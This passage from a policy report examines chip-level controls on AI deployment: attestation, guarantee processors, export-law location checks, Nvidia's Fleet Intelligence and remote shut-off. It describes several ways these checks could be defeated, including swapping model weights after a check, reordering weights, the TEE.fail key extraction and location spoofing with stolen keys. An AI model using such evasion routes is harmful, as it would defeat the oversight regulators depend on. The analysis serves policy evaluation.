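Attestation comes closest to answering that question. A chip calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, which is a short number derived from the whole file and, for practical purposes, unique to that file. The chip signs the fingerprint with its secret key and sends it to a verifier, which compares it with a list of expected values.

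Nvidia already sells chips whose firmware can be checked. According to Nvidia, the chip signs measurements using certificates that trace back to the company, and a program on the server collects them. An Nvidia service then compares them with reference values recorded when the firmware was made, and returns a pass or a fail. The checks run daily or whenever the operator asks. They can show that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware, but they don't identify the AI model running on it.

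To turn this into a deployment gate, engineers would have to extend the measurement to the model's weights and the program that runs them, and disable the chip when the verifier rejected the result. Ensuring that the chip runs the same model it measured would be harder. Weights reach a chip as ordinary data, so an owner could load an approved model for the daily check and replace it a minute later. To prevent this, the chip would have to control everything that entered its memory after the check.

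Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the most ambitious design. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes attaching a small trusted computer, the guarantee processor, to each AI chip to check that the chip's use follows agreed rules. A secure enclosure would protect both from physical tampering. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers ways to build this, from software and firmware changes to new hardware. In its "interlock" design, the guarantee processor sits on the path that data takes into and out of the chip, where it could block data that breaks a rule. The rules could be updated, so a government could start with simple limits on computing and add checks on models later.

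### Recognising a modified model

A regulator with such chips would still have to decide which fingerprints to accept. Changing even one of a model's trillion parameters produces a completely different fingerprint, so anyone could get around a list of banned models by making a trivial change.

A list of approved models would block an altered copy of a dangerous model, but it would also block every harmless model that nobody had submitted for approval. Businesses constantly adapt models to their own data, and many compress them to save memory. Both changes give the model a new fingerprint. If 10,000 companies each updated one customised model a month, the regulator would receive 120,000 new fingerprints a year, whereas CAISI has averaged about 24 evaluations a year.

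The simplest remedy is to let an approved developer sign the variants of its own models. The technology is mature, since phone makers have long used signatures to decide which apps a phone will run. But the developer would then decide which versions to release, so the gate would no longer be independent.

A second approach is to record how each variant was made. The chip would sign a statement that it started with an approved model, trained it for a certain number of operations and produced the model with the new fingerprint. The regulator could accept small changes automatically and examine large ones. This would work fairly well for a model's raw abilities, which a little extra training rarely transforms, but badly for safeguards, which researchers have repeatedly removed with very little training. Proving that a training record is complete and accurate is also still a research problem.

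A regulator could instead compare the weights, and treat models whose weights are nearly the same as one model. This would catch careless users, but others could reorder parts of the network to make the weights look different without changing the model's answers. The comparison would have to allow for every such trick.

The chips could also test the model. Petrie and colleagues hope that guarantee processors could run evaluations without revealing the developer's weights to the tester or the test questions to the developer. Each variant of a model would then get its own result and would not need to be on a list. But an automatic test would have to be much shorter than AISI's Zero Energy range, and nobody would read the records for signs of cheating.

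Encryption might help with closed models. Some chips can already prove what firmware they are running before they receive the key to an encrypted file. If a developer encrypted its weights and a government tester held part of the key, no chip could run that copy without the tester's agreement. But unless the developer had trained the model on protected chips from the start, it would have had an unencrypted copy, and proving that it had deleted every such copy would be very hard.

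App signing and firmware attestation are commercial products, but the parts that would recognise a modified model are still at the research stage. No AI chip on sale appears to have a guarantee processor.

### How long new chips take to replace old ones

Even a perfect design would at first cover only chips sold after its introduction. Suppose the world's stock of AI computing power grows by a factor g each year, every new chip has the check, and owners neither update nor scrap their old ones. After t years the stock is g^t times its original size, and the old chips make up 1/g^t of it, so the share with the check is 1 − 1/g^t. If g is 2.5, that gives 1 − 1/2.5 = 60% after one year and 1 − 1/6.25 = 84% after two.

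Epoch AI's estimates suggest that 2.5 is a reasonable figure. Epoch estimates that the computing power of installed Nvidia chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, and that of the main AI chips from all makers about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

| Yearly growth factor | Covered after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 50% | 75% | 88% |
| 2.3 | 57% | 81% | 92% |
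| 2.5 | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| 3.3 | 70% | 91% | 97% |

These are shares of computing power, and the share of individual chips would be lower because new chips are faster than old ones. Owners scrap old chips, which would raise the covered share. A larger uncertainty is whether every new chip would have the check. If a rule applied to only 40% of new computing power, for example because it left out chips used in the United States and chips made in China, the covered share after two years at g = 2.5 would be 34% instead of 84%.

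A high share of covered chips is more useful for controlling training than for controlling deployment. Frontier training runs keep getting larger, so within a few years a developer would struggle to find enough old chips for one. But the old chips could still be used for deployment. If there were ten million of them when the rule began, they could hold 625,000 copies of a trillion-parameter model two years later, even with 84% of chips covered.

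Firmware updates could shorten the wait, since Petrie's design would work on some chips already in use. But the chips' owner has to install them, and someone who bought chips to run a forbidden model would have no reason to install such an update.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original text, published by the US Congress, would have given the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require location verification on exported chips. On 26 March 2026, a House committee approved a rewritten version by 42 votes to 0, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) calls this version "light regulation" because it does not force companies to build in location tracking or a remote shut-off.

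The sponsors then tried to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which Congress reliably passes. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that by November the Senate's version of the act included it, along with two other bills on chip exports. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval the sponsors needed to include all three bills in the final package. People who spoke to Eastland for *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* said the bills had changed little in the negotiations. Both chambers still had to pass the package, and the president had to sign it.

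Representative Bill Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he offered to the House in June, would give the Commerce Department 210 days to study possible mechanisms and a year to issue a final rule. From then on, anyone exporting an advanced data-centre chip would need a reliable way to verify that nobody had illegally diverted it to China or another country of concern. Timing signals from a landmark server would count, but so would regular inspections or signed statements from an American company that it still controlled all the chips, so an exporter could comply without changing the chip.

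The text also states that it does not direct the Secretary to require a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or a location check that needs new hardware. It does not ban such mandates, since it leaves the Secretary's other powers over exports intact. The Secretary could waive the law's requirements if they put an undue burden on American competitiveness and other conditions were met, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed analysis.

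The department would have up to two years to assess stronger measures, including protection against tampering, and up to two more to require them. If the bill became law in December 2026, the first rule would be due in December 2027, and the stronger one might not come until December 2030. If total exported computing power grew 2.5-fold a year and old chips were not updated, the first rule would cover about 84% of it by the end of 2029.

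The requirements would not stop the deployment of an unsafe model. They don't apply to chips inside the United States, where most leading developers work, and they concern a chip's location regardless of which model it runs. However, the law would let the department keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, similar to the register of chip sales that Heim and colleagues favour.

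### Nvidia's location software

Before Congress acted, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. It announced this on 30 November 2026, days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify to the Senate. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 chips. That is enough for about three of the 30,000-chip training clusters described earlier, but a small share of the chips Nvidia has sold.

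Nvidia introduced the software in 2025 as a maintenance tool. A program on each server reports temperatures, power use, faults and other data to an Nvidia cloud service. According to TechSpot, the software also shows operators where their chips are. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it estimates location from data about the server and from communication delays, which is broadly the landmark method. The attestation feature works only on Nvidia's two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

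The program is read-only, so it can report that a chip is missing or in the wrong place but cannot switch the chip off. The customer installs and runs the program, so a customer that wanted to hide its chips could disconnect them, and Nvidia would see only that they had stopped reporting. That would still be useful evidence if someone followed it up, and the June text of the Chip Security Act would let the department require companies to report chips whose location they could not confirm.

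It is unclear what happens to a neocloud that refuses. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says that Nvidia has disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalties, and TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that it has given no timetable. Nvidia has some leverage besides refusing later orders. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* described a report that cloud companies in the region must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. Nvidia will also continue to inspect customers' sites in person.

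The announcement weakens one of the industry's arguments. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body for chip companies, had earlier called the mechanisms in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is now requiring one of them abroad. But the number of monitored chips doesn't show whether the mechanism works against smugglers, because it doesn't measure how many diverted chips the software has caught.

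### Remote shut-off

China and Nvidia have both objected to chips that someone else could switch off, although China accused Nvidia of already making them. In the summer of 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator claimed that American experts had revealed location tracking and remote shut-off in Nvidia's chips. It demanded documents about the alleged backdoor, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. China does not appear to have published evidence for the claim.

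In reply, Nvidia said in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The statement was also aimed at politicians in Washington who wanted such controls. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025), the company's main argument was that a hidden control gives hackers a way in. Nvidia cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device that would have let the government decrypt private calls. A researcher found a serious flaw in it, few people wanted to buy it, and the government abandoned it.

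The Clipper comparison fits a secret kill switch better than an offline licence. A kill switch lets someone send a command to a working chip, so the chip has to accept commands over a network, and a hacker may learn to imitate them. A chip with an offline licence stops when the licence expires, which the buyer knows in advance, and it needs no outside connection. The licence check still adds code that may contain mistakes, but engineers could publish that code for others to examine.

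For a foreign buyer, the practical difference is smaller, because whoever signs the licences can disable the chips by refusing to renew them. A government that has seen Washington cut off its allies' access to Fable 5 in an evening would have good reason to worry about a data centre that needed American permission every month. Nvidia also warns of harm to its users and lists hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic management among the systems that contain its chips. A rule limited to large data-centre chips would exempt most of this equipment, but it would still affect a hospital that rents computing power from a cloud company.

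Splitting the signing power among several organisations would reduce the danger. If a licence needed signatures from any three of five organisations, no government could refuse it alone, and a thief who stole one organisation's key could not forge it. The organisations could be in different countries, which an international agreement would probably require. But a dispute that kept three of them from signing could stop chips that nobody intended to stop.

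### Tampering and stolen keys

A cloud company relies on locked doors and its own staff to enforce a refusal, but a chip that enforces a rule on its owner sits in the owner's building for years, where the owner can open, probe and modify it.

Petrie acknowledges that attackers could get round firmware licensing, but argues that some attacks would need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. These obstacles are a good defence against a forbidden training run. If defeating the check cost $5,000 per chip, a developer with 30,000 chips would have to spend $150 million and would need a workshop large enough to attract attention. A group that needed only 16 chips to run one copy of a model would spend $80,000. A flaw in the firmware would be worse, because an attacker who found it could use the same software on every chip at almost no extra cost.

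Physical attacks may cost less than $5,000. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a device they built for less than $1,000. The device reads the data passing between a server's processor and its memory, and the researchers used it to extract secret attestation keys from Intel processors. With those keys they could also undermine the protection that Nvidia's chips offer when attached to such a server. Chip makers generally say that their attestation does not protect against someone with physical access to the machine. That limit is reasonable when a bank uses attestation to check on a cloud company it broadly trusts, but it is a serious weakness when a government wants to check on the machine's owner, who has physical access.

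The damage from a stolen key depends on whether it belongs to a chip or to the regulator. Someone who extracts one chip's key can make another computer pose as that chip. A computer in Kuala Lumpur could then answer the landmark server within 10 milliseconds while the real chip worked in Shenzhen. Each chip has its own key, so the thief would have to repeat the attack for every chip, but someone who stole the regulator's signing key could issue unlimited licences for all the chips. Nvidia has already lost comparable keys. In 2022, hackers stole and leaked two of its certificates for signing software, which criminals used to make malicious programs look genuine.

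Supporters reply that a check can be useful without being perfect. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes chips that report their location, need regular authorisation and lock themselves if someone tampers with them. Their stated purpose is to reduce the number of working chips that smugglers deliver, not to achieve perfect security. This is sensible for export controls, because halving the number of smuggled chips would roughly halve the benefit to the buyer. The argument is weaker for a deployment gate, because a single copy of a dangerous model on 16 altered chips may be enough to cause the harm.

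### Sales and rival chips

A former congressman argues in a Townhall column that requiring permission to run a chip makes it less attractive. In 1998 he voted to treat commercial satellites as munitions for export purposes. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, and he now thinks the vote damaged the American industry. He fears that new chip rules would harm American chipmakers in the same way, and points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

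The Huawei figures show that buyers in China have an alternative to Nvidia, and an American licence or location check would not cover Huawei's chips. The figures don't show that location checks lose sales, because American export controls had already restricted what Nvidia could sell in China. Customers elsewhere might also pay more for a chip that no foreign government could disable. A location check would burden them much less than a licence that expires, so it would probably lose fewer sales.

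The checks could also increase sales. Petrie suggests that a government might allow exports of licensed chips to customers it would otherwise refuse, because it could stop renewing the licences. Huizenga's text calls for the Commerce Department to consider relaxing export rules for chips with security mechanisms. Richard Rudometkin, the head of sales at International Computer Concepts, an American company that sells Nvidia servers in Malaysia, told Martin that the new US rules were "another hurdle" for honest customers. But he said his company would promise to install Fleet Intelligence if that would help those customers get approved.

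Chip makers would have to cooperate, and some of them also develop frontier models. Google, for example, designs the chips it uses to train and run Gemini. If Google also wrote the firmware and held the signing keys, it could exempt its own models from the check. For the gate to be independent, outside engineers would have to inspect the design, and someone other than Google would have to sign the licences.
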